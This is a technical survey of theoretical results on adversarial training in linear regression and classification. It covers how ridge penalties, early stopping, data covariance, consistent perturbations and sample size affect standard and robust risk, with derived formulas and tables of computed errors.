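The regression model has p standard normal inputs and responses y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩, where θ₀ has length 1. The learner uses ridge regression without an adversary. At test time, an ℓ2 adversary applies consistent perturbations, which leave the true response unchanged. Because the target is linear, these are the perturbations at right angles to θ₀.

Donhauser and colleagues left the adversary out of training because ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training already acts much like a ridge penalty, which would confound the comparison. Training against consistent perturbations instead would reveal the direction of θ₀, and the learner would recover θ₀ exactly.

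As before, the fitted vector is sθ₀ plus a part perpendicular to θ₀, here of length t. The adversary can exploit only the perpendicular part, so the robust risk, measured against the noiseless response, is

R + ε²t² + 2√(2/π) · εt√R, with R = (1 − s)² + t².

R is the standard risk. Donhauser and colleagues computed its limit with random-matrix theory, allowing for noise of variance σ² in the responses. Their formula is equivalent to

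t² = (s²/δ)(R + σ²).

A heavier penalty makes s smaller. Without a penalty, s equals δ when there is less than one example per dimension, and 1 when there is more. The table gives the robust risk at ε = 0.4, calculated from these formulas. The noisy columns use σ² = 0.2. Predicting zero has a risk of 1.

| Examples per dimension, δ | No noise: no penalty | No noise: best penalty | Noise: no penalty | Noise: best penalty |
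|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.41 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Even without noise, adding the first data makes the exact fit worse under attack. Its robust risk peaks near δ = 0.08 and stays above that of predicting zero until about δ = 0.27. With the best penalty, the risk never rises as data are added. Without noise, the penalty reduces the risk only modestly, by about 3% at δ = 0.5, but with noise it removes an infinite peak. In simulations with 1000 examples, the risks closely matched the theory. Donhauser and colleagues chose the penalty using the true risk, which a practitioner would have to estimate by cross-validation.

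### Why a penalty helps when there is no noise to fit

When n is below p, the shortest exact fit misses the part of θ₀ outside the space spanned by the training inputs, so it has a component perpendicular to θ₀. This component comes from having too few examples and would be there even with perfect labels.

Without noise, the exact fit has the lowest standard risk of all the ridge solutions. A slight penalty barely changes the standard risk, because the risk curve is flat near its minimum, but it immediately shortens the perpendicular part and so reduces the damage from the attack. So when δ is below 1, for every positive attack budget there is some penalty that lowers the robust risk. At δ = 0.5, the best penalty raises the standard risk from 0.50 to 0.52 and cuts t² from 0.25 to 0.19.

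This also explains why the benefit is easy to miss. Someone who tuned the penalty on unperturbed data would set it to zero.

### Classification with one relevant input

In the classification problem, the label is the sign of the first input coordinate, so the true vector is 1-sparse (it has a single non-zero entry). Donhauser and colleagues trained with the logistic loss, an ℓ∞ adversary and a ridge penalty. When the data are robustly separable, the trained classifier approaches the robust maximum-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero.

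Their main experiments used ε = 0.1 and 1000 examples, with eight dimensions per example in several of them. The robust risk is now the error rate under consistent perturbations. They reported the results as plots, but solving the limiting equations for this case gives numbers. When trained with consistent perturbations, the maximum-margin classifier has a standard error of about 7% and a robust risk of about 30%. A very heavy penalty reduces both to about 2%.

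The difference comes from how many irrelevant inputs each classifier uses. The maximum-margin classifier must give every training example a large margin. In high dimension the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so raising all the margins takes many small weights. By the same calculation, it puts weight on about 500 of the 8000 inputs, and an ℓ∞ adversary can move all of those 500 at once.

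Donhauser and colleagues conjectured that a heavy penalty keeps the weights so small that the logistic loss is almost linear. Training would then maximise the average margin and no longer depend on the few hardest examples. It would drop any irrelevant input whose average association with the label is below ε, leaving about a dozen of them. They supported this conjecture with simulations, in which the robust risk closely followed the ratio of the classifier's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm.

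Ordinary adversarial training can introduce label noise because it may use inconsistent perturbations, which can change an example's true label. At ε = 0.1, such perturbations can push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary. To rule out this noise as the reason the unpenalised classifier did worse than the penalised one, Donhauser and colleagues also trained with consistent perturbations, which cannot cross the boundary. The robust risks were similar with both kinds of perturbation, and the unpenalised classifier was still worse.

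At larger budgets, inconsistent perturbations gave the better unpenalised classifier because they made an exact fit impossible. Flipping enough of the training labels also made the data no longer robustly separable, and the unpenalised classifier's robust risk fell. The classifier with the best ridge penalty still did better at every noise level tested.

The benefit depends on the attack. With ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, even the best penalty hardly changed either error, because an ℓ2 adversary mostly rescales the weights.

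Donhauser and colleagues also trained small neural networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, after removing the images that were hard to fit. Stopping early still gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence. This pattern, called robust overfitting, is well known in deep networks.

### Which rises in error does tuning remove?

For ridge regression on Gaussian inputs, if the penalty is tuned to minimize either the standard or the adversarial risk, that risk never increases with δ, with or without noise and for every ℓ2 budget. This is because, at a fixed s, the formula for t² shows that t and R both fall as data are added, so both risks fall too. More data also widens the range of s that a penalty can produce.

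In the first section, the adversarial risk of tuned ridge regression rose from 2.00 to about 2.34 as data accumulated because the penalty was chosen to minimise the standard risk. Choosing the penalty to minimise the adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 instead keeps that risk at 2.00 until about δ = 0.93. It then falls to 1.97 at δ = 2 and 1.88 at δ = 5.

For adversarial training with an added penalty, choosing the best penalty guarantees only that the result is no worse than θ = 0, which a heavy enough penalty returns. In the regression example with σ = V = 1, predicting zero has a standard risk of 2.00, so tuning would remove the peak of about 2.5 at ε = 0.5. In classification, a zero vector has a hinge loss of 1, so tuning would remove the infinite loss at the separability threshold. These bounds do not prove that the tuned curves always fall as training data is added.

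A penalty cannprevent the harm from training with too large an attack budget ε. In regression with ε = 1, adversarial training returns θ = 0 once data are plentiful, and adding a penalty keeps θ at 0. In classification against a strong adversary, a penalty cannot bring back the useful coordinates that training discards. In both cases training has already shrunk the coefficients too much, and only a smaller attack budget in training would restore the lost accuracy.

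### Stopping gradient descent early

Early stopping also shrinks a model. Scetbon and Dohmatob studied gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss, starting from zero, with unlimited data. There is no sampling error to overfit in this setting, so any benefit comes from the shrinkage alone. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the model after training time T is

θ(T) = (I − exp(−TΣ))θ₀.

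When the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the model at time T is θ₀ multiplied by 1 − exp(−T), so training passes through every scaled-down version of θ₀. One of these has the lowest possible adversarial risk under an ℓ2 attack, and stopping at the right time reaches it. With unit variance, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 1, the right time is T = 0.69, when the model is halfway to θ₀ and has an adversarial risk of 0.90 against the noiseless response. Training to the end gives a risk of 1.00. At ε = 3, the final model has a risk of 9, while the untrained model has a risk of 1.

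With correlated inputs, the best stopping time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the lowest possible. Gradient descent stopped at time T is close to ridge regression with a penalty proportional to 1/T, and the best model under an ℓ2 attack is a ridge solution.

The guarantee fails when the attack can shift some inputs much further than others. Scetbon and Dohmatob constructed an example with two uncorrelated inputs. In one instance, the true weights are 0.1 and 1, and the adversary can move the first input by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. The robust choice is to drop the first input, which gives an adversarial risk of about 0.04. Gradient descent learns both weights at the same rate, and the best model along its path has an adversarial risk of 0.91.

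An ℓ∞ attack can cause the same problem. Suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated inputs, one with a weight of 1 and the rest with weights of 0.001, and ε = 0.1. The small weights contribute little to the prediction, but the adversary can exploit all of them together. Dropping them gives an adversarial risk of about 0.04, compared with 0.97 at the best stopping time.

Scetbon and Dohmatob's remedy is to rescale the inputs before training, so that gradient descent learns some weights faster than others. If the inputs are uncorrelated, a suitable rescaling and stopping time bring the adversarial risk within about 11% of the optimum for every ℓp attack. The rescaling must suit both the attack and the true weights, which makes it hard to choose in practice.

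### Adversarial training one example at a time

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) computes how the risk changes during adversarial training. The algorithm is streaming stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a new example, finds its worst-case perturbation exactly, and moves θ against the gradient with a step size of γ/p. The algorithm uses each example once, so the number of steps divided by p is the sampling ratio δ, and a curve of risk against training time is also a curve of risk against the amount of data.

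In high dimension, this curve converges to the solution of a system of differential equations. In general the system has separate equations for each principal direction of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs and ‖θ₀‖ = 1, it reduces to two, one for the overlap m = ⟨θ, θ₀⟩ and one for the squared length B = ‖θ‖²:

dm/dδ = γ[a(1 − m) − cm],

dB/dδ = 2γ[a(m − B) − cB] + γ²A.

The standard risk is S = σ² + 1 − 2m + B, and A is the adversarial risk. The other two quantities are

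a = 1 + √(2/π) · ε√(B/S) and c = ε² + √(2/π) · ε√(S/B).

The *a* terms pull θ towards θ₀, and the *c* terms pull it towards zero. The last term, γ²A, is the noise from training on one example at a time. So adversarial training behaves like ridge regression with step size γa and penalty c/a, both of which change during training. The penalty is strong while θ is short and the errors are large, and it weakens as the fit improves. Sabelli simulated ridge regression with these changing settings, and its adversarial risk closely followed the curve for adversarial training.

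One example per dimension has no special role in these equations, because the algorithm never fits all its past examples at once. With σ = 1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, a numerical solution starting near zero gives a standard risk that falls from 2.0 to about 1.8 at δ = 1, 1.6 at δ = 2 and 1.5 at δ = 4. Adversarial training to convergence on the same data peaks at about 2.5 near δ = 0.6, though it reaches 1.4 by δ = 2. The single pass avoids the peak but benefits less from plentiful data. Its adversarial risk stays slightly above 2.0 over this range.

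### How the adversary limits the step size

In ordinary least squares without noise, any constant step size γ below 2 moves θ steadily towards θ₀ for these inputs. θ₀ fits every example exactly, so the random part of the steps vanishes as the error shrinks. Under attack, examples still have a positive worst-case loss at the population robust minimiser, and the steps remain random there. Sabelli derived the largest γ for which the distance to that minimiser still shrinks, and showed that this limit falls to zero at the minimiser, so no constant step size can guarantee steady progress.

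For example, suppose ε = 0.5 and there is no noise, so θ₀ is also the population robust minimiser. If θ differs from θ₀ by a perpendicular error of length 0.1, γ must be below about 0.31. Once the error shrinks to 0.01, γ must be below about 0.03.

A constant step size also raises the final risk. In this example, with a step size of γ = 0.5, the equations settle at a standard risk of 0.047 and an adversarial risk of 0.41. For γ = 0.1 the values are 0.002 and 0.28, and as γ goes to zero they approach 0 and 0.25. Ordinary training would reach 0 and 0.25 with any constant γ below 2. More data removes the excess risk only if the step size shrinks during training. Sabelli's formula for the final risk assumes that the ratio of ‖θ‖ to the root-mean-square error settles, which it did in simulations over a range of budgets and step sizes.

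Sabelli also compared two ways of adjusting the step size during training. Exact line search picks the step that most reduces the adversarial risk at that iteration, while the Polyak step size picks the one that brings θ closest to the population robust minimiser. The two performed similarly when the inputs had nearly equal variances. When the variances were very unequal, line search could take much smaller steps, but the difference shrank at large budgets, where the effective penalty is strong. Computing either step size requires knowing θ₀ and the input distribution, so both rules are benchmarks for practical schedules.

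## How do the attack's norm and the structure of the data change the results?

Most of the exact results so far assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and an attack of a given length does the most damage where they vary least. On such data, adversarial training can leave a permanent robust-standard gap in classification even under an ℓ2 attack, although there is no such gap when all the variances are equal. Other kinds of structure weaken the attack. Some of the damage also disappears if we exclude perturbations that change the correct answer.

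### Directions that vary by different amounts

Tanner and colleagues described the problem with three covariance matrices. The first gives the variance of the Gaussian inputs in each direction. The second sets how far the adversary can move an input in each direction at test time. The third, the defence matrix, sets the same limits for the attacks used in training. The label of an input x is the sign of ⟨x, θ₀⟩, possibly with noise. In their block model, the coordinates fall into a few groups, and each matrix has one value per group.

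With unlimited data, their equations reduce to a simple rule. In a block where the inputs have variance ψ and the defence has strength Δ, adversarial training multiplies the true weights by

1/(1 + cΔ/ψ),

up to an overall factor that does not affect predictions. The number c is the same in every block. It is zero without an adversary in training and grows without bound as the training budget approaches the level at which the model collapses to θ = 0.

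With only one block, all the weights shrink by the same factor, which does not change the predictions. Tanner and colleagues proved that the errors with and without adversarial training then differ by at most a constant divided by δ. This bound cannot hold for very large training budgets, although they stated it for all budgets. With noise-free labels and inputs of variance 1, unlimited data gives θ = 0 once the budget exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, for the same reason as in the Gaussian mixture.

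With two blocks, the direction of θ can change. Suppose half the coordinates have variance 4 and the other half 0.25, and each half contributes equally to the true score ⟨x, θ₀⟩. The true weight vector must then be four times as long in the low-variance block, which makes that block easier to attack. The table gives the errors with unlimited data, noise-free labels and an ℓ2 test budget of 0.2, in units where each block contributes a variance of 1 to the score. The first column is the low-variance block's factor from the rule above, divided by the high-variance block's factor.

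| Relative weight on the low-variance block | Standard error | Correct, but within the attack's reach | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| 0.25 | 17.2% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.06 (just before collapse) | 23.0% | 4.3% | 27.3% |

As the training budget grows, the errors of a defence that treats both blocks alike change from those in the table's second row to those in the rows below. The adversarial error is lowest near a relative weight of 0.6, where the standard error is 7.8%. More data cannot remove this trade-off, because these errors already assume unlimited data.

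A defence that protects only the high-variance block corresponds to the first row, where both errors are worse than with ordinary training. Setting the defence proportional to the variance changes nothing, since Δ/ψ is then equal in both blocks. Tanner and colleagues likewise found in their plots that protecting the low-variance block more strongly raised the standard error and reduced the number of correct predictions within reach of the attack. The sum of these two quantities could rise or fall. They concluded that uniform protection works well because it already affects the low-variance directions most. On the image datasets CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, they found that uniform protection and protection inversely proportional to the variance were both effective.

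Their formal statement of this result appears to contain two slips. First, it assigns the extra protection to the high-variance block, which would have the opposite effect by the rule above. Second, the inequality that determines when the extra protection lowers the adversarial error seems reversed. Every sufficiently weak attack satisfies it as written, but as the attack weakens, the adversarial error approaches the standard error, which the extra protection raises.

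### Which directions can be defended for free?

Adversarial training can defend a direction without reducing accuracy if the true score does not depend on that direction. Any weight the trained model puts on it comes from sampling error, so shrinking that weight helps on unperturbed inputs as well as under attack. When Tanner and colleagues concentrated the attack on directions nearly orthogonal to θ₀, a large enough training budget made the adversarial error equal to the standard error. When they aligned the attack with θ₀, the model could gain robustness only by losing useful signal. One particular training budget then minimized the adversarial error, and a practitioner would have to find it by cross-validation.

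More data also shrinks the weights that come from sampling error, so it has part of the defence's effect in the harmless directions. It does not help in the same way along θ₀, where the weights should be large.

A ridge penalty cannot fully replace adversarial training. Tanner and colleagues found that the error at a finite sampling ratio depended on the training budget even when the variances were equal and the ridge penalty was chosen to minimise standard error. For small budgets, they approximated adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one on the length of θ and one on its squared length, both measured with the defence matrix. The first penalty appears because the attack lowers every margin by an amount proportional to the length. It remains important when θ is short and the squared penalty is negligible.

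### Matching the penalty to the attack

An ℓ∞ attack lowers each margin by the attack budget times ‖θ‖₁, so it seems natural to penalise ‖θ‖₁ rather than ‖θ‖₂. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* tests this idea with an exact analysis of classifiers that combine adversarial training with a penalty λΣ|θⱼ|ᵐ, where m = 2 gives the ridge penalty and m = 1 the lasso penalty. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, the loss is logistic, and λ is set to its best value for each m.

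The paper finds that the lasso penalty (exponent 1) beats the ridge penalty (exponent 2) under ℓ∞ attacks when the budget is large and data are scarce. At one example per dimension, the best exponent falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows, so neither penalty is best at intermediate budgets. In general, the best exponent moves towards that of the attack's dual norm. With 0.1 examples per dimension, it approaches 2 under an ℓ2 attack and 3 under an ℓ3/2 attack.

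The paper plots these differences, but they are easy to calculate when the number of examples per dimension, δ = n/p, is very small. If the ℓ∞ budget is ε/√p per coordinate, the effect of the attack depends on ε‖θ‖₁/(√p‖θ‖₂). A ridge-penalised classifier trained on a few Gaussian examples has approximately Gaussian weights, which makes this quantity about 0.80ε. With a lasso penalty, some solution has at most n non-zero weights, so the quantity is at most ε√δ and vanishes as δ goes to zero.

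Both classifiers have a standard error near 50% in this limit. The lasso classifier's adversarial error is also about 50%, while the ridge classifier's is Φ(0.80ε), or 56% at ε = 0.2, 66% at ε = 0.5 and 79% at ε = 1. The advantage of the matching penalty grows quickly with the budget, but it has little practical value here because a classifier that gives every input the same label also has an error of 50%.

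A second argument in the paper does not require Gaussian data. It bounds the difference between test and training error by a sum that includes

(ε / (2√n)) · (the largest dual norm the penalty allows).

Directly limiting the dual norm keeps this term small. The term also falls as 1/√n, which may explain why the choice of penalty matters most when data are scarce. The bound is only a guide to choosing a penalty, because the true error may be far below it.

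Matching the penalty to the attack also helps when the adversary can move some coordinates further than others. In an example with two equal blocks of coordinates, three quadratic penalties were compared. The one that weighted each block according to the attack's dual norm performed best, and its advantage grew with the attack budget. The choice of optimiser can also act as an implicit penalty. Gradient descent favours solutions with a small ℓ2 norm, and other first-order algorithms favour other norms, so an optimiser can suit an attack well or badly.

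### Data with few underlying dimensions

Many datasets vary along far fewer dimensions than they have input coordinates. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cited estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and about 35 for small colour photographs with 3072 values. They modelled such data as x = Wz, where z has k latent coordinates and W is a p × k matrix. They also allowed an increasing function to act on each coordinate of Wz.

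The label depends on z through either a Gaussian mixture or a model such as logistic regression. For an attack of size ε in an ℓq norm with q ≥ 2, Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that the most accurate classifier has the same standard and adversarial error in the limit if

ε · p^(1/2 − 1/q) / σ_min(W) → 0.

Here σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, which measures how strongly the weakest latent direction affects the inputs. No classifier can have an adversarial error below the lowest standard error, so under this condition a single classifier nearly minimizes both errors.

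The reason is easiest to see for a Gaussian mixture with class means ±m in the latent space and an ℓ2 attack. The best classifier computes ⟨z, m⟩ from x, using a weight vector no longer than ‖m‖/σ_min(W). The attack can therefore shift ⟨z, m⟩ by at most ε‖m‖/σ_min(W), while the standard deviation of ⟨z, m⟩ is ‖m‖. If σ_min(W) is large compared with ε, almost no inputs are close enough to the boundary for the attack to change their predicted class.

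Suppose every input coordinate has noise variance 1 and all the singular values are equal. Each singular value is then √(p/k), where p/k is the number of inputs per latent dimension, so the condition is that ε is small compared with √(p/k). With ‖m‖ = 1 and ε = 1, the standard error is 15.9%. The adversarial error is 50% when p/k = 1, 31% when p/k = 4 and 18% when p/k = 100.

The trade-off disappears in this example because the attack becomes weak relative to the data. The class centres in the input space move apart in proportion to √(p/k), while the attack's budget stays fixed. If the budget grew at the same rate, the trade-off would remain. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the condition requires a per-coordinate budget much smaller than 1/√k, regardless of the number of input coordinates.

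With equal singular values, one can also carry over the earlier results on sample size. A weight vector θ acts on the latent coordinates as b = Wᵀθ, and the shortest θ that produces a given b has length ‖b‖√(k/p). Adversarial training of a linear model under an ℓ2 attack is therefore the same problem as training on the k latent coordinates with a budget of

ε√(k/p).

The relevant sampling ratio becomes n/k. For example, with p = 10,000, k = 100 and ε = 5, the effective budget is 0.5. The peak in hinge loss, which occurred at 1.51 examples per dimension in the isotropic mixture, then occurs at about 151 examples. In regression, the permanent gap for small budgets was proportional to ε², so at a fixed ε it shrinks in proportion to k/p.

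Low-dimensional structure does not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that a classifier using only the first input coordinate stays vulnerable by a fixed amount, whatever p and k are. When x = Wz, however, adversarial training finds a protected classifier without being given W. Weight components orthogonal to every possible input Wz leave the training margins unchanged but make attacks stronger, so training removes them. In simulations with 300 examples and 100 input coordinates, the difference between the two errors also shrank when the inputs were nonlinear functions of Wz, such as tanh.

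This theorem is about the difference between standard and adversarial error for one classifier. It does not establish how many examples adversarial training needs to match the accuracy of ordinary training. The result is compatible with Bahmani's general bound, which does not force a trade-off here because few inputs are close enough to the most accurate classifier's decision boundary for the attack to push them across it.

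### Counting only perturbations that preserve the answer

In the earlier example with ε = 0.5, even the true classifier θ₀ had an adversarial error of 38%, because some perturbations move inputs across the true boundary. The usual error measure uses the original label, so θ₀'s correct answers on these perturbed inputs count as errors.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* proposes the consistent robust error, which allows only perturbations orthogonal to θ₀, since these leave the true score ⟨x, θ₀⟩ unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, because a perturbation can change the score of an input far from the boundary without changing its label. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the usual adversarial error is an upper bound.

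For a linear classifier θ at an angle a to θ₀, an ℓ2 adversary can now exploit only the part of θ orthogonal to θ₀, whose length is ‖θ‖ sin a. With noise-free labels, the consistent error at budget ε therefore equals the usual adversarial error at the smaller budget ε sin a. For standard normal inputs, this gives

consistent error = E[Φ(ε − |g| / tan a)],

where g is a standard normal variable.

The next table applies this formula to the averaging classifier, for which tan a = √(π/(2δ)) in the proportional limit. The budget is 0.5.

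| Examples per dimension, δ | Standard error | Usual adversarial error | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 38.3% | 6.9% |
| unlimited | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

The usual adversarial error levels off at 38.3%, which suggests that more data soon stops helping, but the consistent error keeps falling to zero. Once the classifier is close to θ₀, the consistent attack multiplies its standard error by about 1.75, and at ε = 1 the factor would be about 2.7. The paper's own curves for trained classifiers show the same pattern: both errors start at the same value, and the consistent error falls faster. Some consistent attacks remain possible at any finite sampling ratio, because even the best estimate of θ₀ is slightly misaligned.

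The paper also studies classifiers that see noisy, transformed versions of the true inputs, and it varies the number of features separately. When the penalty and training budget were tuned, every error measure fell as data were added. Over a moderate range, adding features lowered the consistent error but raised the share of inputs that the model classified correctly without an attack but incorrectly under a consistent one. Both trends eventually reverse. In the extreme limit, the classifier's standard error approaches 50%, so an attack has fewer correct answers to change.

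### Can a consistent adversary be too strong?

In the strong-adversary regimes of earlier sections, the population robust minimiser was less accurate than the best standard model, and more data moved the trained model towards that minimiser. This cannot happen with consistent perturbations if the learner can represent the true score. These perturbations do not change the output of θ₀, so its consistent error equals its standard error at every budget. Any other classifier's consistent error is at least its own standard error, which is at least the standard error of θ₀, so no classifier has a lower consistent error than θ₀.

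This argument applies to training as well as testing only if the training perturbations are also consistent, so ordinary adversarial training can still do harm at large budgets. With a single input coordinate, as in the example of Min and colleagues, only a zero perturbation preserves the score, so the consistent error equals the standard error. That error still eventually rises with more data when the training budget exceeds the class mean. The perturbations used in training cause this rise, so changing how the test error is measured does not remove it.

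A strong-adversary regime can also return, even with consistent training, if the learner does not see everything that determines the label. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, where both are independent standard normal variables, but the learner sees only x₁. The classifier sign(x₁) has a standard error of 25%. An adversary can raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the same amount without changing the score, which gives a consistent error of

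Φ(ε/√2)².

When ε is above 0.77, this exceeds 50%, and the learner would do better under attack by giving every input the same label. With the linear loss from the earlier sections, training against these perturbations discards x₁ when ε is above 0.80 and data are plentiful, so the standard error rises to 50%. If the learner also saw x₂, it could use the true classifier and make no mistakes at any budget.

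## When is the harm a small-sample effect that more data removes?

With unlimited data, ordinary training reaches the lowest standard risk available to the learner, while adversarial training reaches the population robust minimiser. If that minimiser has the same standard risk as the best standard model, any harm comes from having too few examples, and more data removes it. If its standard risk is higher, the difference remains even with unlimited data.

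*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple condition for a problem to pass this test. Let f\*(x) be the expected response at input x. If no allowed perturbation changes f\*(x) and the learner can represent f\*, then f\* minimises both risks under squared loss, for the same reason that no classifier could beat θ₀ under consistent perturbations in the last section.

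For classification, they proved the same result for the 0-1 loss when perturbations leave the most likely label unchanged. For the smoother losses that practitioners usually train with, such as the logistic loss, the argument also requires the label probabilities to stay the same. This condition fails in problems like the one constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), where robustness and accuracy conflict however much data the learner has.

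### A staircase that looks like a line

Harm can still occur at small sample sizes when a problem passes the test. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this with a single-input regression problem. Its training objective is convex, so poor optimisation cannot be the cause.

The input is usually a whole number 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a small probability q, it is a whole number plus or minus ε, where ε is less than ½. The response is the nearest whole number plus noise, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. The adversary can move an input only within its own step, so the expected response never changes.

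The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with a penalty on its squared second derivative. A straight line has zero penalty and is off by ε only at the rare off-centre inputs, so its standard risk is only qε² above the minimum. Ordinary training finds this line from a few examples.

Adversarial training also has to fit the perturbed versions of each example, so its curve must be flat at every step in the training data. This makes the curve extrapolate badly. With ε = 0.1, no noise, and training examples only at the centres of steps 0 to 4, the smoothest curve through these points and their perturbations predicts about 4.1 at step 8, while the straight line correctly predicts 8.

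In simulations, Raghunathan and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each method. With few examples, adversarial training had the higher standard risk. The gap shrank as data accumulated and eventually changed sign, because adversarial training predicts correctly on off-centre inputs that are missing from the training data. Both methods converge to the staircase, so the gap then goes to zero.

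The harm depends on the robust function being more complicated than another function that is nearly as accurate. In an experiment where the true function was flat, adversarial training had lower standard risk than standard training at every sample size, because forcing the curve to be level around each example reduced the effect of noise. Without noise, the two methods did equally well on this function.

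### When correct extra examples hurt

The staircase is a special case of a problem with adding correctly labelled examples. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in linear regression without noise in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They compared the shortest vector that fits the original data with the shortest one that also fits some consistent perturbations of those data.

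Suppose there are three features and the true weight vector is θ₀ = (1, 0, 1). The only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), with response 1. The shortest vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which has the correct third weight but the wrong first weight. Now add the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), whose true response is also 1. The shortest vector that fits both points is (½, ½, 1). It splits the new response equally between the first two features, although only the first of them affects the response.

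Whether this raises the standard risk depends on how much each input varies. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances v₁ and v₂, the risks are

without the extra point: v₁,

with the extra point: (v₁ + v₂)/4.

For v₁ = v₂ = 1, the extra point halves the risk. For v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, it raises the risk from 1 to 2.75. The better first weight saves 0.75, but the mistaken second weight costs 2.5. For a general true vector (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) with θ₁ + θ₂ positive, the extra point hurts exactly when

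v₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > v₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

Raghunathan and colleagues proved a formula for any number of inputs and extra points. Let a be the part of θ₀ that the extra points newly reveal, b the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The extra points then reduce the standard risk by

aᵀΣa + 2bᵀΣa.

The extra points do harm when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, which is never negative. In the example with v₂ = 10, a is (½, ½, 0) and b is (½, −½, 0), so the two terms are 2.75 and −4.5.

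Extra points cannot hurt if all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because a and b are then perpendicular and the formula's second term vanishes. Most of the exact analyses in earlier sections assume such inputs, so this kind of harm cannot occur in them. A single extra point also cannot hurt if it lies along a principal direction of the inputs.

Finally, the harm disappears if the original and extra points together span the whole input space, because b is then zero and the fit recovers θ₀ exactly. For inputs with a continuous distribution, p ordinary examples are enough to span the space, so from n = p onwards both methods return θ₀ and the gap is zero.

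With less data, we need another way to learn how the inputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues recommended robust self-training, which uses a model trained in the ordinary way to label extra unlabelled inputs, then trains a robust model on them.

### Adversarial training can also raise the adversarial error

The harm discussed so far is to standard risk, but with few examples, adversarial training can also leave a model more vulnerable to the attack it trained against. More data must eventually remove this second harm if training and testing use the same loss and attack budget, because with unlimited data adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk by definition.

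Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that the harm occurs in a linear classification problem. The first input coordinate equals μ in one class and −μ in the other. The other p − 1 coordinates are normal noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than μ, so it weakens the signal without reversing it. Clarysse and colleagues call an attack that concentrates on the signal a "directed attack". The classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes, even under attack.

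They analysed the robust maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches. It can gain margin from the signal, and it can also gain margin by memorising the noise. Let γ be the largest margin that a vector of length 1 can give every training example using the noise coordinates alone. With weight a on the signal and b on the best noise direction, the smallest margin under attack is

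a(μ − ε_train) + bγ.

For a weight vector of fixed length, this is largest when a and b are in the ratio (μ − ε_train) to γ. A larger training budget therefore moves weight from the signal to the noise. The resulting error under an attack of size ε_test is

Φ(−(μ − ε_train)(μ − ε_test)/(σγ)).

When n is below p − 1, this error rises with every increase in the training budget, whatever the test budget. The standard error therefore rises too, since it is the case ε_test = 0.

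Clarysse and colleagues also gave a high-probability lower bound on the increase. Its proof omits a factor of 2 in the exponent of the normal density, so the bound holds for a narrower range of training budgets than the theorem states. This error does not affect the exact formula above.

With few examples, memorising is easy because the noise parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The margin γ is then about σ√(p/n), and it shrinks as data accumulate. In the proportional limit it solves

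δ · E[(γ/σ + g)₊²] = 1,

where g is a standard normal variable. The next table uses this equation with p = 1000, μ = 3 and σ = 1, a setting that Clarysse and colleagues simulated at n = 50. The attack budget is 2.5 at test time and in adversarial training.

| Training examples, n | Ordinary training: standard error | Ordinary training: adversarial error | Adversarial training: standard error | Adversarial training: adversarial error |
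|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 46.7% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| 1000 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29.8% |
| 1500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| above about 2000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two middle columns agree because the formula is symmetric in the training and test budgets. At n = 500, adversarial training raises the adversarial error by 33 percentage points. The harm is smaller at n = 10, where ordinary training also recovers little of the signal.

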